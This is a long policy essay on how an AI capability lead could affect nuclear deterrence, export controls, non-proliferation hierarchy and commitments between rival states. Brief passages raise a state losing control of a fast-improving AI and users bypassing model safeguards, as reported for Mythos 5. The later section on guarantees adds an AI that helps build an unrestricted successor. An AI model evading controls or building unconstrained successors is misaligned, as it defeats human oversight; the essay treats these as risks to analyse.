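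Stopping missiles has long cost more than building them. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, each dollar that one side spends on missiles forces the other to spend ten on defence. The article argues that AI could reverse this if it automated most of the design and production work for one side only. If that side's interceptors cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, building far more interceptors would become rational.

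### Three hundred warheads

A simple calculation shows how good all this would have to be. Take a country with 300 nuclear warheads. An attacker destroys each one before launch with probability 0.95, and its defences intercept each survivor with probability 0.9. The chance that a given warhead gets through both is

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

so the average number that arrive is 300 × 0.005 = 1.5. If all the successes and failures are independent, the chance that none arrives is

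(1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

Suppose a state attacks a rival that has 300 nuclear warheads. If the first strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying each warhead, and missile defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one that survives and is launched, the attacker still has a 78 percent chance of losing at least one city. This assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others and that every warhead that gets through hits a city.

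For a 95 percent chance that no warhead arrives, the combined leak rate, q, has to satisfy (1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.95, which gives q ≈ 0.00017, or about one warhead in 5,850. The attacker could reach this by raising the success rates of both its strike and its defence to about 98.7 percent. Against a larger arsenal, even those rates would not give a 95 percent chance. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia deploy 1,550 strategic warheads each, and with the original success rates the chance of stopping that many is about 0.04 percent.

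Extra interceptors quickly improve the defender's odds. If interceptors succeed or fail independently, firing two at each surviving warhead instead of one raises the chance that nothing arrives from 22 to 86 percent. Firing three raises it to 98.5 percent and takes only about 45 interceptors, because about fifteen warheads survive the first strike on average. Arguments like Aschenbrenner's, in which factories produce thousands of interceptors per missile, rely heavily on this effect.

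But the multiplication works only if the failures are independent, and real failures often have a common cause. A submarine carries many warheads, so missing one boat means missing all of them. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next one of the same design. Common causes can leave the average number of arriving warheads unchanged and still transform the gamble:

| How failures happen | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives | Average number if any arrive |
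|---|---|---|---|
| Every warhead and interceptor independent | 1.5 | 22% | 1.9 |
| Five submarines with 60 warheads each; 5% chance of missing each boat | 1.5 | 77% | 6.6 |
| Missile defence works perfectly or, with 10% probability, not at all | 1.5 | 90% | 15 |

In the last two rows, the attacker is much more likely to escape unharmed, but if the attack fails, it loses several cities or more. It also cannot know beforehand which row describes its own weapons.

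The attacker could not establish by testing that its leak rate was low enough. To be 95 percent confident from trials alone that the rate is below 0.017 percent, it would need about 17,500 independent trials without a leak. It could not run even one on the real target, with an enemy crew trying to survive. Small errors in the estimates also matter a great deal. If the first strike destroyed 90 percent of the warheads instead of 95, an average of three would arrive, and the chance that none would arrive would fall from 22 percent to 5.

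### Why many analysts expect deterrence to survive

James Fearon, who developed the bargaining model of war, contributed an essay to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by RAND. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find hidden weapons or build a leak-proof missile defence, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The arithmetic supports his argument, because the attacker must stop nearly every warhead. If the country in the example doubled its arsenal to 600, the attacker's chance of escaping would fall from 22 percent to 5. Decoys can also reduce that chance, and they often cost much less than real warheads.

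The interview summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* points out that if only 5 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, it could still do enormous damage to the United States. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect most leaders to refuse to take that risk without complete certainty. They add that the United States did not try to conquer the world during its nuclear monopoly.

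Complete certainty may be too high a standard. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory would have to be for a first strike to be worthwhile. If π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, D the damage from failure and I the cost of the strike itself, the threshold is

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, an attack with a 22 percent chance of success would be justified only if victory were worth about 359, more than three times the damage from failure. With a 95 percent chance, victory would have to be worth only about 6. A leader who relied only on this calculation might well attack at 95 percent. But the leaders Winter-Levy and Lalwani have in mind would put D so high that no realistic prize could justify the risk, and they would have good reason to doubt any claim that π was 0.95.

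Coates reaches a similar conclusion on technical grounds. According to Patell and Guest's account of the argument, the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require meeting a series of demanding technical conditions. Coates thinks it unlikely that sole possession of powerful AI would be enough. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, puts the chance below 10 percent, even assuming that only one country has superintelligence.

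Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any country could get that far ahead, partly because rivals could steal its AI models. They cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would protect an AI company from a determined operation by a well-resourced state. Most observers place the leading companies at level two or three, and reaching the next two levels would probably take more than a few months. A rival that stole the leader's model could close much of the gap if it had people who could run and improve it. But it would not get the leader's chips or factories, and the theft would come too late if the leader had already built its sensors and interceptors.

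They also think that a state could be the first to set off an intelligence explosion and still fail to gain a decisive advantage, because it might lose control of the AI. The faster the systems improve, the less time anyone has to make sure the state stays in control.

### What much stronger AI might change

Deterrence depends on some things remaining hard, such as finding a quiet submarine in a large ocean. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that planners can count on this. They write that the pace of building defence systems used to be compatible with the pace of scientific progress. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes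 to a warhead typically take a decade.

AI has already advanced several scientific fields faster than expected. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at the pace of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would not have predicted the shapes of complex proteins as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold does until the 2070s. An AI weather model runs about 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. Another AI system found nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, whereas researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year.

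These examples are impressive, but they come from areas with plenty of data or inexpensive ways to check an answer. Most of the 400,000 predicted compounds have not yet been made in a laboratory. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether undersea detection is more like protein folding or more like building a jet engine. Generous and colleagues include identifying undersea vehicles among the problems that large numbers of AI agents could work on cheaply, because checking each attempt by computer is inexpensive. That seems right for software that finds a submarine in existing recordings, but less obviously right if the existing sensors never picked up the submarine's sound.

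*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers a hypothetical case in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. A submarine that takes eleven years to build would then enter service after the equivalent of 110 years of progress in submarine detection at the ordinary rate. The paper is not independent support for the Los Alamos argument, since Jason Pruet is an author of both papers.

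A country can sometimes respond without a new submarine, by keeping more of its existing boats at sea, moving its launchers more often or building decoys. Some of these steps take only weeks. Even Generous and colleagues think that constant innovation could probably always preserve America's ability to retaliate, by using many kinds of weapon that do not share the same weakness, although they warn that this could start an arms race. They also know of no AI breakthrough so far that could undermine American military superiority.

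The speed of the change therefore matters as much as its size. In Rodriguez's summary, Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast jump in AI could leave rivals dangerously vulnerable until they adapted. Weaker nuclear states would be at greatest risk. North Korea has fewer weapons to hide than Russia and is less able to invent countermeasures, so the United States might be able to disarm it with a lead far too small to be decisive against Russia.

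Disarming a rival would not guarantee control over it. The United States has destroyed thousands of targets in Iran without getting the government to obey. To hold a decisive strategic advantage in Coates's sense, a state that had removed China's nuclear weapons would still have to make 1.4 billion people do what it wanted, and do so indefinitely. It might threaten to use its own nuclear weapons to achieve this, but such threats have a poor record.

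### Why the fear is dangerous anyway

A government may take precautions without proof that its rival can disarm it. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. In Patell and Guest's model of preventive war, the threatened state doesn't need to be certain that it will be dominated. It attacks if the chance of being dominated, multiplied by the harm domination would do, is greater than the harm war would do.

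If Chinese leaders rated domination at −100 and a preventive war at −20, for example, they would attack once they thought the chance of domination was above 20 percent. They would estimate that chance by multiplying three others: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get one, and that it would use it against China. If they put each at 50 percent, the chance of domination would be 12.5 percent and they would wait. At 70 percent each, it would be 34 percent and they would attack, even if a decisive advantage was in fact impossible.

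The true harm to a state from attacking a nuclear power is probably much closer to the harm of being dominated, which is one reason to doubt that a government would attack. Patell and Guest note that estimates of the danger vary enormously, from the high estimates of Hendrycks and his colleagues to the low ones of RAND researchers led by Zachary Burdette.

AI progress is also unusually hard to observe from outside. In 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test by flying weather aircraft with paper filters that caught radioactive dust. Some senior officials still refused to believe it until they saw more evidence, as the Modern War Institute recounts. No comparable method is likely to detect a breakthrough inside a data centre, and governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles. Each side may therefore believe that the other is further ahead than it really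 is.

In another essay in the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from this long period of ambiguity, and that faster development could make the world more stable by ending it sooner. Faster development would help only if the answer were reassuring or everyone learned it at the same time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race would leave less time to calm a crisis or negotiate an agreement.

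States that fear losing their nuclear deterrent may also make their nuclear forces more dangerous. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, writing for LawAI, expect such states to adopt high-risk strategies to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. A government might authorize more officers to launch, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors detect signs of an attack, before anyone can rule out a false alarm. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating the decision to retaliate, as a precedent, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind.

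The stronger side can make the opposite mistake and believe in an advantage it does not have. Its AI might estimate that a first strike had a 95 percent chance of preventing retaliation, using simulations that assume interceptors fail independently of one another. A president who had just watched similar systems find thousands of real targets in Iran might be inclined to believe the estimate.

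## How leading states keep others behind

A state can stay ahead of others without disarming them. It can refuse to sell them its best technology, write rules that give it rights they lack, get them to rely on its services, or decide which of them may use its newest systems. The first three methods have a long history, but government limits on who may use a particular AI model are much newer.

### Rifles and machine tools

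In July 1890 the colonial powers and several other governments signed the Brussels Act, a treaty against the African slave trade. It also banned imports of rifles and modern ammunition into a zone from the southern Sahara to about the Limpopo River, except under official control. Colonial governments could still arm their own troops, and traders could sell Africans old smooth-bore flintlocks. The signatories argued, correctly, that slave raiders depended on guns, but the same clauses also protected colonial armies from Africans with modern rifles.

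The ban could work only if every supplier obeyed it, but France and Italy both wanted influence over Ethiopia, so Menelik could buy the rifles his army used at Adwa. Inside the colonies, the treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of conquest, because colonial governments could confiscate guns without a treaty. A later embargo probably hurt Ethiopia more than the ban had. In the summer of 1935, as Italy prepared to invade Ethiopia, Britain and France refused to sell arms to either country, and Ethiopia, unlike Italy, did not make its own.

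In 1949 the United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the communist countries. It operated without a treaty. Officials met in Paris and kept lists of restricted weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods such as computers and machine tools. Any member could veto an exception to the lists. CoCom lasted until 1994, though its members often disagreed. From 1952 they restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union, until Britain, which wanted the trade, dropped the extra restrictions in 1957. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

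CoCom's embargo probably helped to keep Soviet computers behind. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, and their first copies appeared about seven years after the originals. But Soviet factories also had poor components and little competition, so the country might have fallen behind even without the embargo. The embargo also didn't stop the Soviet Union from matching American nuclear forces. A government can shift much of the harm from an embargo onto civilians by giving missile programs priority for scarce electronics.

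### Controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying its most powerful AI chips and many of the machines for making them. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC in Taiwan has to obey them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by selling slightly weaker versions in China, and a year later the United States restricted those too.

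The United States has since alternately tightened and loosened its export controls. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a rule that took effect in November 2023 required a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters in China, wherever the company wanted to use them. A much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have limited sales to most countries, but the Commerce Department decided in May 2025 not to enforce it. In January 2026 the department loosened the controls on China itself by agreeing to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips there case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences to supply Chinese companies' operations in other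 countries.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres, and on 16 November 2026 the United States moved to stop that. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that data centres anywhere in the world will need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies from China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the same rule requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Secretary thinks chips sold there are especially likely to end up elsewhere.

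Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. The research firm SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It is too early to know how much the rule will slow Chinese developers.

### What the controls did to China's chip supply

About 72 percent of the AI compute that companies have installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself. The largest Chinese designer is Huawei, and Epoch AI compares its output with Nvidia's:

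| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

At these rates, Nvidia produces as much computing power in two weeks as Huawei does in a year. Even if Huawei's output doubled every year while Nvidia's grew by 50%, Huawei would need about eleven years to catch up.

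Epoch AI expects the gap to widen first. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. It has relied on smuggling and on a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch AI thinks will run out this year. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei has adapted by designing one version of its newest chip for tasks that can run on slower, more common memory.

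The controls on chipmaking machines also limit Huawei. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures its chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC's transistor density at about half of TSMC's, and Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's, until at least 2030.

The ban on finished chips has leaked more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. The estimate is highly uncertain, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade figures offer some support. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

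Meanwhile, Chinese buyers have turned to Chinese chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it had 34 percent and Huawei had 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). These shares count chips, however, and a Huawei chip is much less powerful than one of Nvidia's best. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) finds that developers of the most advanced models still prefer Nvidia.

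The controls do not fully explain this shift. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that they correlate with faster Chinese chip production, which does not prove that they caused it. Beijing had set up a state fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. But Huawei would have found it much harder to win customers if they could have bought as many of Nvidia's best chips as they liked.

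CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but concludes that they can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. CFR, another American think tank, also wants to keep them, because the performance gap between the best American and Chinese chips is growing. Huawei's growth is compatible with both positions, because the controls can speed up the development of China's own industry and still leave China with fewer good chips than it would have without them.

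The effect on Chinese models is much weaker. The best open-weight one is only about three months behind its American rivals. Rented and smuggled chips help explain this, as does distillation. Hugging Face says scarcity probably also pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which they then published. The shortage may matter more for running many copies of a model than for training one. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices in China could also explain that.

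### Unequal rules for nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gives different rights to states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 than to those that had not. The first group, called nuclear-weapon states, consists of the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept international inspections of its nuclear material. India, which first tested a bomb in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

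The other members got two promises in return. They may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and Article VI requires all parties to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, though it sets no deadline for disarmament. The non-nuclear states had some leverage at first because the treaty was due to run for only 25 years, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. As part of that agreement, the nuclear states promised a ban on nuclear tests. Diplomats finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it is still not in force.

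The NPT has done well at limiting the number of nuclear states. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit, because many members never wanted a bomb and others had American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

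The nuclear states have kept their side of the bargain less well. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000, mainly because the United States and Russia cut their arsenals after the Cold War. But New START, the last treaty limiting those arsenals, has expired, and all five recognised nuclear states still plan to keep their weapons.

In April and May 2026, diplomats from 130 states met in New York to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but for the third conference in a row they failed to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks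 on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection.

An agreement on Iran would not have satisfied many non-nuclear states. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear states had worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. The remaining text called for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames both the Iran war and the nuclear states' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired the conference, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". But the treaty remains in force, and its members plan to review it again in 2031.

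### The power to cut others off

A state that relies on foreign weapons, satellites or software can lose access to them in a dispute with the supplier. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains why this dependence gives a few states so much power. Global networks tend to grow around a small number of hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the network that everyone else already uses. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect").

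The best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used its data to trace terrorists' money. In 2018 President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions. European governments wanted to keep the agreement, but SWIFT still suspended several Iranian banks. Britain, France and Germany then created INSTEX, a separate channel for trade with Iran. Few companies would risk American penalties to use it, because most valued the American market far more than the Iranian one. INSTEX completed only one transaction, a sale of medical goods, before it was closed in 2023.

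Ukraine depends on the United States for weapons and intelligence. In March 2025, days after the two countries' presidents quarrelled in the Oval Office, the United States suspended both. It restored them about a week later, when Ukraine agreed to a proposed thirty-day ceasefire. This is fairly direct evidence of hierarchy, because Ukraine accepted something it had recently resisted.

Private companies can cut off foreign customers too. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by a Russian company, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India had not adopted those sanctions. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An army that runs its targeting software on a foreign cloud may not be able to wait that long for service to return.

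Dependence can be mutual. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, missiles and electronics. When it restricted exports in 2025, some foreign car factories had to stop production, and the United States eased some of its own measures in the truce that followed. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. A smaller country usually controls no comparable supply, so it has less to bargain with.

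### Protection in return for obedience

Lake describes hierarchy more favourably than Farrell and Newman do. He sees it as a trade in which states give up some sovereignty in return for protection. In his theory, the dominant state has to pay for that protection and limit its own demands, or the others will stop seeing its authority as legitimate. Lake treats American troops in a country, and the country's lack of alliances with other powers, as signs of American authority over its security.

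His theory fits Japan and Germany well. Both could build nuclear weapons but have long relied on American ones. The theory also predicts that the United States will sometimes accept risks for its subordinates, as it did in Berlin in 1948.

South Korea is harder to classify. In the early 1970s it began a secret nuclear weapons programme because it feared that American troops would leave. The United States threatened to end its security cooperation unless South Korea gave up the plan. In 1976 Seoul cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium, and American troops stayed. Lake can explain this as a renewal of the bargain, while Farrell and Newman's argument would lead us to expect such a threat from a state that others depend on. Both are partly right, because protection gives the weaker state a reason to obey, and the more it relies on that protection, the more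 it stands to lose by disobeying.

### Access to Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities, which can help defenders as well as attackers. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic blocked all its customers from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for the public. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, the American government wanted the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including Anthropic employees in the United States. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Officials also reportedly feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

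The US order that cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos applied to American allies too. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access, while some early corporate testers, including Cisco, kept a preview version.

Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that safeguards were good enough to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The permission covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government then lifted the remaining controls, as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains. Fable 5 became available to everyone again, while Mythos 5 stayed within Project Glasswing, Anthropic's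 programme for approved partners. The company hoped to extend the programme to more users in the US and abroad.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, again only to approved partners. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested earlier Anthropic models, did not get to test it before release, although similar American organisations did. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a report that the decision caused concern within the British government.

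In June the American government decided who could use the model, and in September Anthropic reportedly did. Allied governments had no right to access in either case. The NPT is unequal, but it states its members' rights and they can complain about violations at a conference, whereas a government outside Project Glasswing can only ask to join.

There are good reasons to restrict a tool that can help people break into computers, including that a wide release would have helped criminals. But the restrictions still leave excluded countries behind those with access. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, as Epoch AI estimated, an excluded country should be able to download something like Mythos 5 about half a year later. By then, the approved users will have a newer model. The excluded country can therefore stay behind for as long as the restricted releases continue,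 even though each restriction may matter only for months.

### Order or domination?

Supporters of hierarchy say it keeps dangerous technology in fewer hands and gives weak states less reason to arm. In a world with twenty-five nuclear states, a nuclear war would be much more likely to start by accident or miscalculation. Someone who accepts this argument about nuclear weapons may want similar limits on AI that can attack computer networks or help design biological weapons.

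But unequal rules need enforcement, which can lead to war. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by the need to stop Iraq from having forbidden weapons, and Iran's nuclear programme was a major motive for the current war. To show that hierarchy reduces war, its supporters would have to weigh these wars against the ones it prevented, which nobody can observe.

Force can also make the excluded state try harder. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011, after studying Iraqi sources, that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret programme.

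Many governments outside the leading group describe the ranking as domination. In 1998, after India tested nuclear weapons again, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests in an article titled *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. In the Havana declaration of 2023, China and the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries. After the 2026 review conference, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and South Africa said in a joint statement with Ireland and New Zealand that they had expected "more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States". India, however, wanted recognition as a nuclear power, whereas these six countries want everyone to disarm.

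China objects to the chip controls. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

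China's position is less consistent than these statements suggest, because it also benefits from unequal rules. It is one of the five recognised nuclear states, and it helped the other four weaken the disarmament text in New York. Its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, told the conference that China had no interest in the multilateral arms control talks the United States had proposed, and accused the United States of trying to shift its responsibility onto others. The American arsenal is several times larger, but China's is growing quickly. China also restricts rare earths, a kind of leverage it condemns when the United States uses it.

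### Which controls lasted

Controls have worked best when few countries could supply the technology and those countries agreed with one another. Under the Brussels Act, there were too many sellers with competing aims. CoCom lasted 45 years because its members shared an enemy and most of them wanted American protection. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and the Dutch government has refused to let it sell them to China. If the Netherlands changed its policy, the United States could lose much of its ability to limit Chinese chipmaking.

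How well a state can withhold a technology also depends on the technology. A lithography machine is as big as a bus and needs regular help from the manufacturer's engineers, so smuggling one would achieve little. But a smuggler can hide AI chips in a shipment of ordinary servers, and a customer abroad can distil a model over the internet. This fits China's position so far, which is furthest behind in chipmaking machines and least behind in models.

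Controls are also more likely to last when those they restrict consent to them. Most NPT members gain something from the treaty, if only the assurance that their neighbours will not get nuclear weapons, so they have reasons to support it even while they resent it. Chinese companies get nothing in return for accepting the chip controls.

Even a rich and determined state can take a long time to find a substitute for a foreign technology. China began work on its BeiDou satellite navigation system in 1994 and completed global coverage in 2020. It no longer needs the American GPS, and it offers BeiDou to other countries, so the United States has lost some leverage over them as well. The American advantage in navigation was temporary, but it lasted for decades, long enough to matter in several wars.

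An export policy that keeps changing may give the leading state the disadvantages of both restricting sales and allowing them. When the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. A new rule or a new president could cut off supply to a Chinese data centre that relied on the H200. The centre's owner therefore has a reason to buy weaker Huawei chips even while Nvidia's are available, and each purchase helps fund Huawei's next design.

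## What could restrain a leading state

Weaker states can protest against export controls, but they would need more than protest to protect them from a leading state that threatened their survival. That state might already have limited its own freedom of action, or its rivals might be able to retaliate. If not, a treaty might ban the weapon it would use, or its own legislators, courts and companies might refuse to cooperate.

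### Promises about future power

Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean exploiting a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not trample them even if AI made this easy. Reassuring them would benefit the United States too, because a rival that fears trampling may start a preventive war, which could be extremely damaging even for the winner.

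A promise alone is weak evidence of restraint, because a government that planned to trample its rivals would make the same promise. Patell and Guest therefore look at costly signals, which are commitments that involve some real loss for the government that makes them. Whether these signals are credible depends on where the loss falls. Suppose trampling is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 40 in a preventive war. If the aggressive government would lose 30 in reputation by breaking a public promise, it would still come out 70 ahead.

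Spending money up front is an even worse way for a government to show restraint. A restrained government would pay up to 40 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 140, because it would avoid the war and also be able to dominate its rival later, so a large payment now is no evidence of restraint.

A deposit is more promising. If the United States left something worth 120 with a third party and would lose it by attacking, even an aggressive government would do better to keep its word. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips, which could sit in a foreign country while Americans used them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But a state strong enough to overpower China might also be strong enough to take the chips back by force.

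All these signals have a version of the commitment problem that Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A loss that looks large today may look small to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Other states might no longer be able to punish it, and American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it.

The other difficulty, called the type shift problem, is that intentions change. President Obama's government agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in 2015, and President Trump restored them three years later. Power might also change a leader who is already in office. Pomeroy's experiments give some support for this, although the effects he found on people's fears were small.

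A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems by making trampling impossible. For example, a developer could train AI models to refuse to help with it, or engineers could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. Nobody yet knows how to make such a guarantee reliable. Users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. A rival would also have to be sure that no secret models existed, and even an AI limited to ordinary research might invent something useful in a first strike or help build a successor without the same limits.

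Narrower guarantees would be easier to build into weapons. Keeping a missile out of Chinese airspace requires only tracking its location, whereas ensuring that a weapon never strikes first requires determining who started the war.

A state can keep its word and still not convince its rival. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. The Soviet Union joined the international ban in 1972 and then secretly built up an enormous biological weapons programme. Some of the scientists who worked on it later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too. The ban provided for no inspections that could have shown them they were wrong.

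The United States might not have to convince its rivals completely. In the earlier example of preventive war, Chinese leaders put the chance of domination at 34 percent and would attack if it were above 20 percent. One of the three estimates behind that figure is a 70 percent chance that the United States would use its advantage against China. If American commitments lowered that estimate to 40 percent and the other two stayed the same, Chinese leaders would put the chance of domination at just under 20 percent and wait. The commitments would need to last only until China caught up or found another way to protect itself.

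### Guarantees built into chips

Special hardware might make a guarantee easier to check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop the chip from breaking an agreed rule.

Each side would have to trust the processor itself. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, so China might reasonably reject an American design. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They think the extra cost could be tolerable, perhaps a rise from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price.

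Someone could also tamper with the chips during production. Suppose inspectors examine one finished chip in every thousand, chosen at random. If a factory has tampered with 1,000 chips, the chance that they pick at least one of them is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If it has tampered with only 100, the chance is about 10 percent. Random checks would therefore work fairly well against a plan to fill a secret data centre with altered chips, but badly against theft, since a single altered device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. So Aarne and Petrie propose several other checks, including cameras and foreign staff in the factories.

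The technology might take several more years to develop, and governments would also have to track the millions of AI chips that companies have already installed without it. The leading state would have to accept limits on its own chips while it was still ahead, when it had the least reason to do so.

### Alliances and nuclear weapons

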